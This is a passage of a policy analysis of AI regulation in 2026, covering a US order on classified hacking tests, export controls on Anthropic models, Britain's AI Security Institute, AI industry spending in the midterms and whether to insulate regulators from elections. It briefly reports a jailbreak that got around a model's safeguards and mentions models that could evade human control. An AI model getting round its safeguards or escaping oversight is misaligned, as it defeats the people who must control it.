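Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, called this a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach, but the shift was cautious. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. The classified tests cover only hacking, and the order does not require anyone to test whether a model would help build a biological weapon or evade human control.

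Hatheway thought the earlier proposal would not solve the safety problem, because companies would help design the review and a review without consequences is not real oversight. She also wanted independent researchers to examine privacy and the reliability of information, which an intelligence agency has little reason to study. But a narrow review has an advantage for a security official, because a short list of dangerous abilities is quicker to test than every possible harm, and companies have less to complain about if they face only a brief delay.

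### Export controls as a recall

Ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licences in that order, the Commerce Department imposed one through other means. Anthropic had released a new model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, the department barred any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or the related but more restricted Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company shut off all access that night.

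Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access too.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

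The warning seems to have come from industry. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic later said that the directive followed a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so it is hard to say which of its interests, if any, the report served. In this case a company's research led officials to restrict a model, whereas the usual complaint is that companies persuade governments to relax the rules.

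The Commerce Department withdrew the controls about three weeks later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Thomas says that informal negotiations ended both restrictions and that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought the improvised approach was working. By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent frontier AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

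The withdrawal was also a relaxation, since the government dropped a ban it had justified on safety grounds. This would have been sensible if Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards or the original concern had been exaggerated. But without the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger had fallen or the company had bargained well.

### Why the administration changed course

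The models' hacking ability best explains the change between 2025 and mid-2026. Mondaq (2026) identifies new frontier models as the catalyst, and *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement. In 2025, officials could describe the dangers of AI as speculative and the Chinese threat as real. A model that can break into American computers makes it harder to separate the dangers of AI from the Chinese threat, because China could use the same model or build one like it.

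Hatheway raises another possibility, that the government had finally noticed the public's concern. Trump signed the order five months before congressional elections. But large majorities had already wanted stricter rules in 2025, when his administration was loosening them. The order also does nothing about jobs or children's safety online, which worry voters more than most other effects of AI. A president trying to please those voters would probably have signed a different order and promoted it as regulation. The White House instead denied that it was overseeing models at all.

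Early access to a powerful hacking model under the new policy could also help the NSA with both of its jobs, breaking into foreign systems and protecting American ones. This doesn't make the order less useful for safety, but an agency may support early access for reasons unrelated to protecting the public, and may be content with access alone.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain narrowed its definition of the problem before its public had seen any such model. In February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also announced a team to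 study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and other security bodies.

This narrowed what the institute would study but repealed no rule, because the institute had never had the power to make rules or block a model. The change was still a real loss for people worried about discrimination by AI. The institute kept working on the most powerful models, as its later warning to Burnham shows, and that work may have become easier to defend in government.

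There is no public evidence that British intelligence or defence officials asked for the new name. Some people see it as a gesture to Washington because of its timing, and Britain had also joined the United States that week in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. But Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair at the time, said it had focused on security from the start, and ministers could have planned the change well before Vance spoke.

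### What security officials want, and what secrecy hides

Security officials, or at least the politicians in charge of them, have resisted limits on what the state may do with AI and favoured limits on what foreigners and criminals may do with it. Both positions give the state more control. This helps explain why the same administration blacklisted Anthropic in March for restricting its models too much, then cut off two of those models in June because it thought they were not restricted enough.

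This redirection has some benefit for frontier models, because tests for hacking or weapons capabilities are safety tests, and an official who fears China has a strong reason to run them. Security officials have no similar reason to defend limits on military use or rules on bias, privacy, or decisions about jobs and loans. A danger that falls between these two groups, such as a model that escapes its developers' control without a foreign enemy's involvement, will get attention only if security officials come to see it as their problem.

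The role of career officials is much harder to judge because the record mostly shows politicians giving them instructions. The NSA may have lobbied hard for the June order, or its director may have learned of the new duty late. Intelligence officers rarely explain their advice in public, and what they tell ministers about China is usually secret. Researchers who rely on speeches and published documents will therefore overstate politicians' role.

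Secrecy also makes it easy to cite security as the reason for a decision made for other purposes. Judge Lin concluded that this had happened in one of Anthropic's cases, but the appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim in the other. Outsiders know this much about the dispute because Anthropic could afford to sue. OpenAI's restriction ended in private talks, so there is no court ruling to explain it.

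The June order may make future relaxation harder to see. If the NSA raises the level of hacking ability at which a model counts as covered, fewer models will go to the government before release. Developers might notice, but the benchmarking is classified, so voters and most members of Congress might never learn about the change or who asked for it.

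## What happened when AI rules and AI money reached the ballot

Very few Americans chose their candidates in November 2026 because of AI. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when pollsters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Most voters want stricter AI rules, but hardly any seem to have voted against a politician for failing to provide them.

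### How much AI mattered to voters

AI ranked low when pollsters let people name their own issues. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked adults to name up to five problems for the government to work on, and AI was not among the ten most common answers. In July 2026, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their congressional candidates to talk about, and 29% named an economic issue, while fewer than 4% named AI (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

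More people called AI important to their vote when pollsters included it in a list of issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 8–12 October in which 35% of respondents counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, far fewer than the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) or the war with Iran (64%). In a Gallup survey the same month, 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction extremely important to their vote.

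The exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor are probably of this second kind. People can rate every issue as important, so a high rating doesn't mean an issue would change anyone's vote. Cygnal's 1% is a better guide to the effect on votes, though it may be too low, because someone who voted mainly on the cost of living may also have been angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices.

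AI may well have become more important to voters during 2026, after months of news about hacking and data centres, but the poll questions differ too much to measure the increase. When people were asked to name issues without prompting, AI was a minor one in both December and July. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

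Senior congressional staff had expected AI to matter little to voters in November. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and living costs. A legislator with such advisers would see little electoral danger in loosening an AI rule. They would also see little reward, unless they believed that lighter rules would bring growth or lower prices, which voters did care about.

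Voters who cared about AI also had no obvious party to reward. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure for any of 12 policy areas. Two September polls gave opposite results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans on the issue, while Rasmussen Reports found a significant advantage for Democrats.

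### Two networks with different aims

Most of the AI industry's election money came through two networks of super PACs. One, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing and wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

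The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave $20 million to an allied nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

It is not entirely clear how much of Anthropic's money went into campaigns. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) says Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the company's money on elections. But Axios reports that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026. That money may have come from other donors, or from an Anthropic gift without that condition.

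Both networks depended on wealthy people in the AI industry, so their contest was largely an argument among elites about how strict the rules should be. At the end of June, Leading the Future held $31.5 million after sending $20 million to its two arms, while the Public First super PACs together held about $2 million.

The writer Molly White, who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, put the AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million, in contests for 68 seats in Congress. Some reports give $250 million, which also includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Combining the two makes the results hard to interpret. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. But most of the money behind those losing campaigns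 was the $64 million that crypto groups had spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

### Early wins in Texas and North Carolina

In March, Leading the Future spent about $500,000 or more on each of three Republicans in House primaries, Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. These were its first three contests, and all three candidates won, in seats that leaned Republican, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Public First did less well. Its three Texas candidates went to runoffs, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat it had supported with $1.6 million, led by just over 1,000 votes.

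The money could have helped Gober, since American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for him. But Steinmann had President Trump's endorsement, which may have mattered more than any advertisement. In another Texas seat, American Mission stayed out of the first round, then spent $579,000 on Tom Sell after he won 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. Groups that back candidates who are already likely to win will often be on the winning side, whether or not their money persuades anybody.

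Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the donors' strategy was to elect "kindred spirits" who already agreed with the industry. If he is right, voters did not need to share the donors' views on AI or even know about them.

Cryptocurrency groups have used the same approach for longer. The largest of them, Fairshake, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White reports that its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. An AI super PAC's overall success rate would be just as uninformative without the same breakdown.

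### Advertisements that left out AI

Texas voters could easily have missed that AI companies had an interest in their primaries. American Mission's advertisement for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as an investment that would help defeat China. The one for Steinmann promised that she would promote "American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that the two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races across the country, and that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI.

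Leading the Future could have told voters that Gober wanted looser AI rules if its strategists had thought that position was popular, but they apparently expected other subjects to win him more votes. Public First's advertisements also mostly avoided AI, although polls show support for stricter rules. Both groups avoided the subject partly because AI mattered little to people's votes. Leading the Future's choice of subjects therefore doesn't show on its own that the industry thought its position was unpopular.

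Groups that campaigned openly on AI mostly wanted stricter rules. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by technology workers, attacked candidates of both parties over AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI in four other contests.

At least one advertisement took the other side. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Even this advertisement objected to regulation by two left-wing politicians whom many Kansas Republicans already disliked, and it is easier to persuade voters of that than to turn them against safety rules in general. The candidate it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, so the advertisement probably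 had little effect on the result.

Leading the Future may also have had reasons to hide its name. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports an October poll in which voters objected to AI money more than to money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

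### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The networks' largest fight was over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One candidate, State Assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent in primaries. Including other groups' spending, outside money in the race passed $40 million, the most in any House primary that year.

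Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. The two leading candidates both favoured strict AI rules, so the result can't be a vote for loose ones, even though Bores's defeat looks like a success for Leading the Future and a warning to other politicians who write AI safety laws.

It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. He was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin told Axios that a backlash against the spending had lifted Bores. Encode wants stricter rules, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, and the $15 million spent in Bores's favour could also explain the rise. Bores's opponent agreed with him on his main issue,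 so voters had to choose between them on other grounds, such as experience or endorsements. Leading the Future did not claim credit for the defeat when Axios asked about it.

The race could still influence AI policy by frightening legislators. Ian Vandewalker, who studies political money at New York University's Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers may fear angering an industry that is likely to spend heavily in future elections. A state legislator who writes a safety bill can now expect a multimillion-dollar campaign against them, and can't count on having $15 million to respond. If a legislator dropped a rule out of fear of this spending, the pressure would have come from donors.

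So far the evidence for such fear is mixed. Doug Fiefia, who had defied the White House over AI, won his Utah primary on the same day that Bores lost. In November, Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate seat after calling AI the most important issue of the election. He had proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency to regulate AI. He beat a Republican whom Alliance for a Better Future had supported with just over $1 million. These results show that politicians can support strict AI policies and still win, though not that such policies win votes.

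### Little money for close races in November

After New York, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

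Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. One of them, Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen, said the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI that might take their jobs. Claypool campaigns against corporate money in politics, so he would probably have criticised the companies whatever they did. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

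AI donors would have had some reason to be cautious even if voters had liked AI. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and relatively few people vote in it, so a few hundred thousand dollars can have a large effect. A network that wants allies in both parties also has a reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress. But Fairshake also seeks allies in both parties, and crypto groups still spent $64 million in Ohio. This contrast somewhat supports the view that AI donors had become worried about how voters would react.

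Their largest bet on a competitive general election race went badly. Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, took over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July. American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting her over the whole cycle, according to Sataua, or nearly $4.1 million, according to White. South Carolina usually elects Republicans comfortably, so the donors may have expected another safe win.

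Graham's opponent, the Democrat Annie Andrews, made the donations a campaign issue. Graham had said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website with that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an advertisement by a group supporting Andrews, which claimed that data centres were paying for Graham's campaign so that they would face no regulations. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

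This is the best evidence from November that a candidate could lose votes by accepting AI money. Andrews's team evidently thought so, because candidates seldom repeat a nickname that doesn't work. But Andrews might have won without mentioning data centres, because she also campaigned on the cost of living, the war and health care, and Democrats won Senate seats that day in states such as Texas, Iowa and Maine, where there was little or no AI money.

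Results from other close races suggest that party mattered more than AI.

| Race | Candidate | Network or position | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future and data centre supporters | $4.1–4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Buckhout (Republican) | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
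| Florida, 25th District | Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Marques (Republican) | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | About $270,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Rutinel (Democrat) | Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

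Five of the six Republicans lost and both Democrats won. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won one of four races and those backed by Public First won two of four, a difference too small to draw conclusions from. The two networks opposed each other directly in Florida, where the candidate backed by the network that wants lighter rules won. Buckhout's defeat is a little more interesting, because Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in a seat that Axios had treated as nearly certain to go Republican. But she lost by only about three points in a very bad year for her party.

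Voters had plenty of other reasons to turn against Republicans. In Pew's July survey, 34% of adults approved of Trump's performance, and 42% of registered voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote against him. After the election, PBS News reported in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) that most voters seemed exhausted by the president. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. It may have in some places, but AI seems very unlikely to have produced a national swing, since 1% of voters said it had driven their choice and neither party had a clear advantage on it.

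A better test would compare Republicans who received AI industry money with similar Republicans who did not, and see whether the first group lost more support. Even this comparison would mainly measure the effect of taking the money. To measure the effect of a candidate's position on AI rules, researchers would also need to know how many voters had heard about that position.

### Votes on data centres

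Ballot measures avoid some of these problems because each covers a single subject. On the day of the midterms, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

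Some of the 27 measures may have passed so easily because organisers proposed them in places where opposition was already strong. That choice of location matters less for the 13 proposals in favour of construction, whose supporters presumably hoped to win. The backlash also crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican voters in the areas that restricted data centres.

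Almost all the measures for strict rules passed, which suggests that voters are not the main source of pressure to relax AI rules. But these votes are weak evidence about safety rules, because people complained mainly about electricity bills, water and damage to the environment. A local ban also leaves a company free to build the data centre elsewhere and train the same model there.

The votes are even compatible with voters thinking in the short term. Residents near a data centre face its drawbacks soon and close to home, while many of its benefits go to people elsewhere, so a short-sighted voter would vote against it. The drawbacks of a frontier safety rule also come early, and its benefits come late, so the same voter could later want the rule dropped for the same reason.

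Some opponents seem to have had wider worries about AI. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether companies would use them to collect more personal information. Persily thought that general anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a local ban was 19 points lower when the data centre came with AI safety standards. Some of the opposition may therefore reflect a wish for stricter AI rules, but the ballot measures can't show how much.

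Data centres did not decide every race in which they came up. In Utah's June primary, Representative Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, who had challenged him over a large data centre project. Moore had declined to oppose the project outright, stressed the importance of data centres to national security and asked for local communities to have a say over water.

Several politicians nevertheless became more wary of data centres as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, saw this change in Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania. He thought they were responding to public opposition, though he had not seen their private polling. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had welcomed data centres as lieutenant governor, sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres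 require.

The electoral argument implies that politicians will loosen rules before an election, but these three moved towards restrictions. Abbott and Husted still lost, while Shapiro won. Their behaviour suggests that politicians will resist what AI companies want when they think enough voters care. This may apply less to safety testing, because voters get an electricity bill every month but few would notice if a company stopped testing its models.

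## Whether insulation from elections is the wrong remedy

Companies, investors and politicians have asked for looser AI rules far more often than voters have. It is tempting to conclude that insulating the rules from elections would only help the people who want to loosen them. The inference has four steps:

1. Voters want strict AI safety rules.
2. Elites press governments to relax those rules.
3. Insulation reduces voters' influence over the rules.
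4. Therefore, insulation makes the rules laxer.

Polls in the United States and Britain support the first step, at least when the questions don't mention a cost to households. But people can want a rule without doing anything to get it, and very few Americans base their vote on AI. If voters already have so little influence over AI rules, insulating those rules from elections can't reduce it much.

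The second step fits most of the decisions in the American and European records, though not all elites wanted lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wanted stronger safeguards, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. An insulated regulator would hear from elites on both sides.

The third step is true but incomplete. Voters influence a regulator mainly by electing the politicians in charge of it, so a regulator that answers less to politicians also answers less to voters. But companies also work through politicians, by funding campaigns, lobbying ministers and warning governors that jobs will move elsewhere. An official whom the president cannot dismiss has less reason to worry about what the president's donors think. The conclusion follows only if insulation reduces voters' influence more than companies' influence, and the argument includes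 no reason to expect that.

### An invented example

Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no safety rules) to 10 (the strictest imaginable). Voters want 8 and the AI industry wants 2. The government takes an average, weighting voters 0.4 and industry 0.6, so strictness is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. These numbers are invented, and real governments do not average people's wishes this neatly.

The table shows how different kinds of insulation would affect strictness. A mandate is the goal the law sets for a regulator, and here it corresponds to a strictness of 7. Where the weights do not add up to 1, strictness is the weighted sum divided by the total weight.

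| Arrangement | Voters' weight | Industry's weight | Mandate's weight | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians decide | 0.4 | 0.6 | none | 4.4 |
| Insulation weakens voters only | 0.2 | 0.6 | none | 3.5 |
| Insulation weakens voters and industry | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 5 |
| Insulation weakens voters only, but the regulator has a mandate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.25 |

If insulation halves voters' influence and leaves industry's unchanged, strictness falls to 3.5, as the inference predicts. This could happen at an agency where nobody can dismiss the officials, but they depend on companies for their budget and their next jobs. If the agency has its own income and its officials cannot later work for those companies, industry loses influence too, and strictness can rise to 5.

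With a strict mandate, strictness reaches 5.25 even though industry keeps all its influence and voters lose half of theirs. But the mandate has to be strict enough, and officials have to give it enough weight. If they give it a weight of 0.8, any mandate below 5.3 would leave the rules laxer than elected politicians would have made them. A mandate of 7 would need a weight of at least 0.28 to improve on the politicians' rules. An instruction to balance safety against innovation might not be strict enough, and an agency that cannot block a dangerous model might not give its mandate enough weight.

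The regulator's mandate here is slightly less strict than what voters want, whereas in the monetary version of the argument the central banker has to dislike inflation more than the public does. The mandate only has to be stricter than the compromise politicians reach under pressure from industry, so the regulator would hold politicians to something close to the public's view.

But politicians also write the mandate, under the same pressure. If they write it in ordinary times, it may come out near 4.4, and insulation would then protect a weak rule from voters who wanted a stronger one. The ten-year moratorium that the US Senate rejected in 2025 would have had this effect by keeping state politicians from tightening the rules. Insulation is more likely to produce strict rules if legislators write the mandate while the public is paying attention, for example after an accident, and the regulator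 keeps to it once attention has moved on.

### Why insulation might still help

Callander wants an independent agency because industry is the main source of pressure, the same fact used to argue against insulating regulators from elections. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Callander expects organised groups to matter more than polls. On that view, bringing a regulator closer to elected politicians mostly brings it closer to the groups that help them win.

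Timing matters a good deal in Callander's proposal. He suggests that American finance might look different if Congress had created its consumer finance agency before the misconduct of the 2000s. A cheaper option is to give an existing agency clear authority over AI early on, before companies can look for the most lenient regulator. Legislators would also have to decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency.

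Insulating policymakers from voters does not by itself insulate them from industry. The European Commission is unelected, yet it gave way to companies and the US government over the AI Act. Giving decisions to an agency can also take them out of public view, where Culpepper found that business does best. Callander's agency would therefore need protection from companies as well as from politicians, or it would resemble the 3.5 case in the example.

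Another reason for insulation is that voters may change their minds about a rule once it burdens them. Suppose voters in the example came to want a strictness of only 3. Elected politicians would then lower strictness from 4.4 to 2.4, while the insulated regulator with a mandate would lower it from 5.25 to about 4.6. A government has to insulate the regulator before voters change their minds, because voters who already resent a rule are unlikely to welcome a law that makes it harder to repeal.

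If the rule turned out to be a mistake, voters would be right to want it changed, but a regulator insulated from elections would be slow to respond. If a disaster led voters to want the strictest possible rules, elected politicians would raise strictness by 0.8 and the insulated regulator by only 0.25, though the regulator's rules would still be slightly stricter than the politicians'.

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how business can use voters without persuading them of anything. He argued that companies punish unwelcome policies by investing less, without having to threaten anybody or even coordinate. Jobs disappear, voters blame the government, and politicians who see this coming drop the policy. The voters may like the policy and never learn that it had anything to do with their jobs.

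British ministers' fear that an AI bill would drive away investment fits Lindblom's account well. In such a case, the pressure comes from business but reaches ministers through elections. Insulation could help because a regulator does not lose office in a recession. But it would help less if the government also gave the regulator a legal duty to promote growth, as governments often do, and the politicians who can abolish the regulator would still have to stand for election.

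Voters may also want strict rules of the wrong kind. The example treats strictness as a single number, but people who want strict AI rules may be thinking of electricity bills, privacy or children's use of chatbots. A government could satisfy many of them by restricting data centres while dropping the testing of frontier models. An expert regulator with a mandate to prevent catastrophic accidents would be less likely to accept that substitution.

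That argument can easily become an excuse for ignoring people. Worries about privacy and jobs are reasonable, and experts have no special authority to rank them below hacking or biological weapons. Nguyen and colleagues think the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. They recommend reserved seats for public interest organisations and protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. A regulator that voters do not trust would also have few defenders when companies attacked it.

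### Who would defend an independent AI regulator

The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that central banks owe their independence to organised support. Banks and other lenders tend to dislike inflation because borrowers repay them in money that buys less. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Posen found that where the financial sector strongly opposed inflation and had the political means to fight it, countries tended to have both independent central banks and low inflation. Once Posen accounted for this opposition, the legal independence of the central bank did little to explain inflation.

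Posen's evidence is limited because he inferred the strength of opposition to inflation from features such as bank regulation and the party system, which could affect inflation in other ways. But his claim is plausible, because a legislature that can create an independent agency can usually abolish it too, and something has to prevent that. If Posen is right, giving an AI regulator a central bank's legal form would do little for safety unless a powerful group wanted the rules to last.

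AI has several candidates, but none is as well placed as finance. Banks and hospitals want protection from AI hacking, but they also want cheap and capable AI. A developer with strict safety practices gains if its rivals have to follow them too, but it could change its mind when its own product is delayed. Auditors would earn money from mandatory audits, so they have a reason to defend the requirement but not to make the audits difficult. Unions and musicians have organisations and public sympathy, but their main concerns are jobs and copyright.

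Insurers may be the closest match, because they lose money when accidents happen. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a law requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. Such a law would also create a wealthy industry with an interest in safety. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it would care a good deal about frequent, moderate accidents and less about how far a catastrophe exceeded that limit.

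The AI industry is currently the best organised group with an interest in AI rules. An independent regulator that the industry supports might survive for the reason Posen gives, but its rules would then probably stay close to what the industry can accept.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of independence

US law can no longer protect most federal regulators from dismissal. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By law, commissioners served seven-year terms and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled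 what remained of a 1935 precedent that had supported it.

The ruling directly covers the FTC, but its reasoning applies much more widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the justices counted writing binding rules, judging cases within the agency and suing in federal court as executive power, which the president must be able to control by dismissing the officials who exercise it. An AI regulator that could force developers to test their models would almost certainly exercise such power. The leaders of a body that only studied models and published its findings might still be protected from dismissal without cause, so Congress can perhaps make an AI body independent, but probably not if it can also compel developers to act.

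The Federal Reserve, the usual model for an insulated AI regulator, kept its removal protection by a five-to-four vote in a separate case decided the same day, *Trump v. Cook*. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts cited the Founders' belief that monetary policy should be free of political interference. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies Are Unconstitutional* (2026) describes the exception as narrow and based on that historical tradition. AI regulation has no such tradition, and Congress could hardly solve the problem by assigning it to the Federal Reserve, because the justices left open how much executive power its governors may exercise while protected.

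The Supreme Court presented dismissal as a form of democratic control because it makes officials answer to the president, who answers to the people. The Court doubted that independence produces expert government and thought it often just made agencies more obedient to Congress. On AI, however, Trump has poorly represented voters, most of whom wanted more regulation. He pressed a Utah legislator to drop a safety bill and signed an order against state AI laws. Voters can hold a president responsible for an AI rule only if they know about it and care enough for it to affect their vote. The power to dismiss officials would also let a president who wanted stricter rules replace a reluctant regulator at once.

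Congress still has some weaker tools. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate approval of appointees, procedures an agency must follow before it acts, quorum requirements, and supermajority votes. On a commission divided between the parties, a supermajority requirement would mean that repealing a safety rule needed the vote of at least one member of the minority party.

That veto would apply to new rules too. A supermajority requirement protects an agency's existing rules, but a new AI regulator would start with none, and a deadlock would leave developers unregulated. The requirement also doesn't force an agency to enforce its rules, so officials who want to relax one can stop inspecting companies, which requires no vote.

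The veto would also disappear if the minority party had no members on the commission. Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had three Republican members and no Democrats. The law allows at most three of its five members to come from one party but does not require any to come from the other. Congress could require four members to be present for a vote, so that at least one would have to come from outside the majority party. But Morgan Lewis expects new lawsuits against party-balance rules and fixed terms in *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026), so this arrangement might not last either.

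### Private regulators modelled on FINRA

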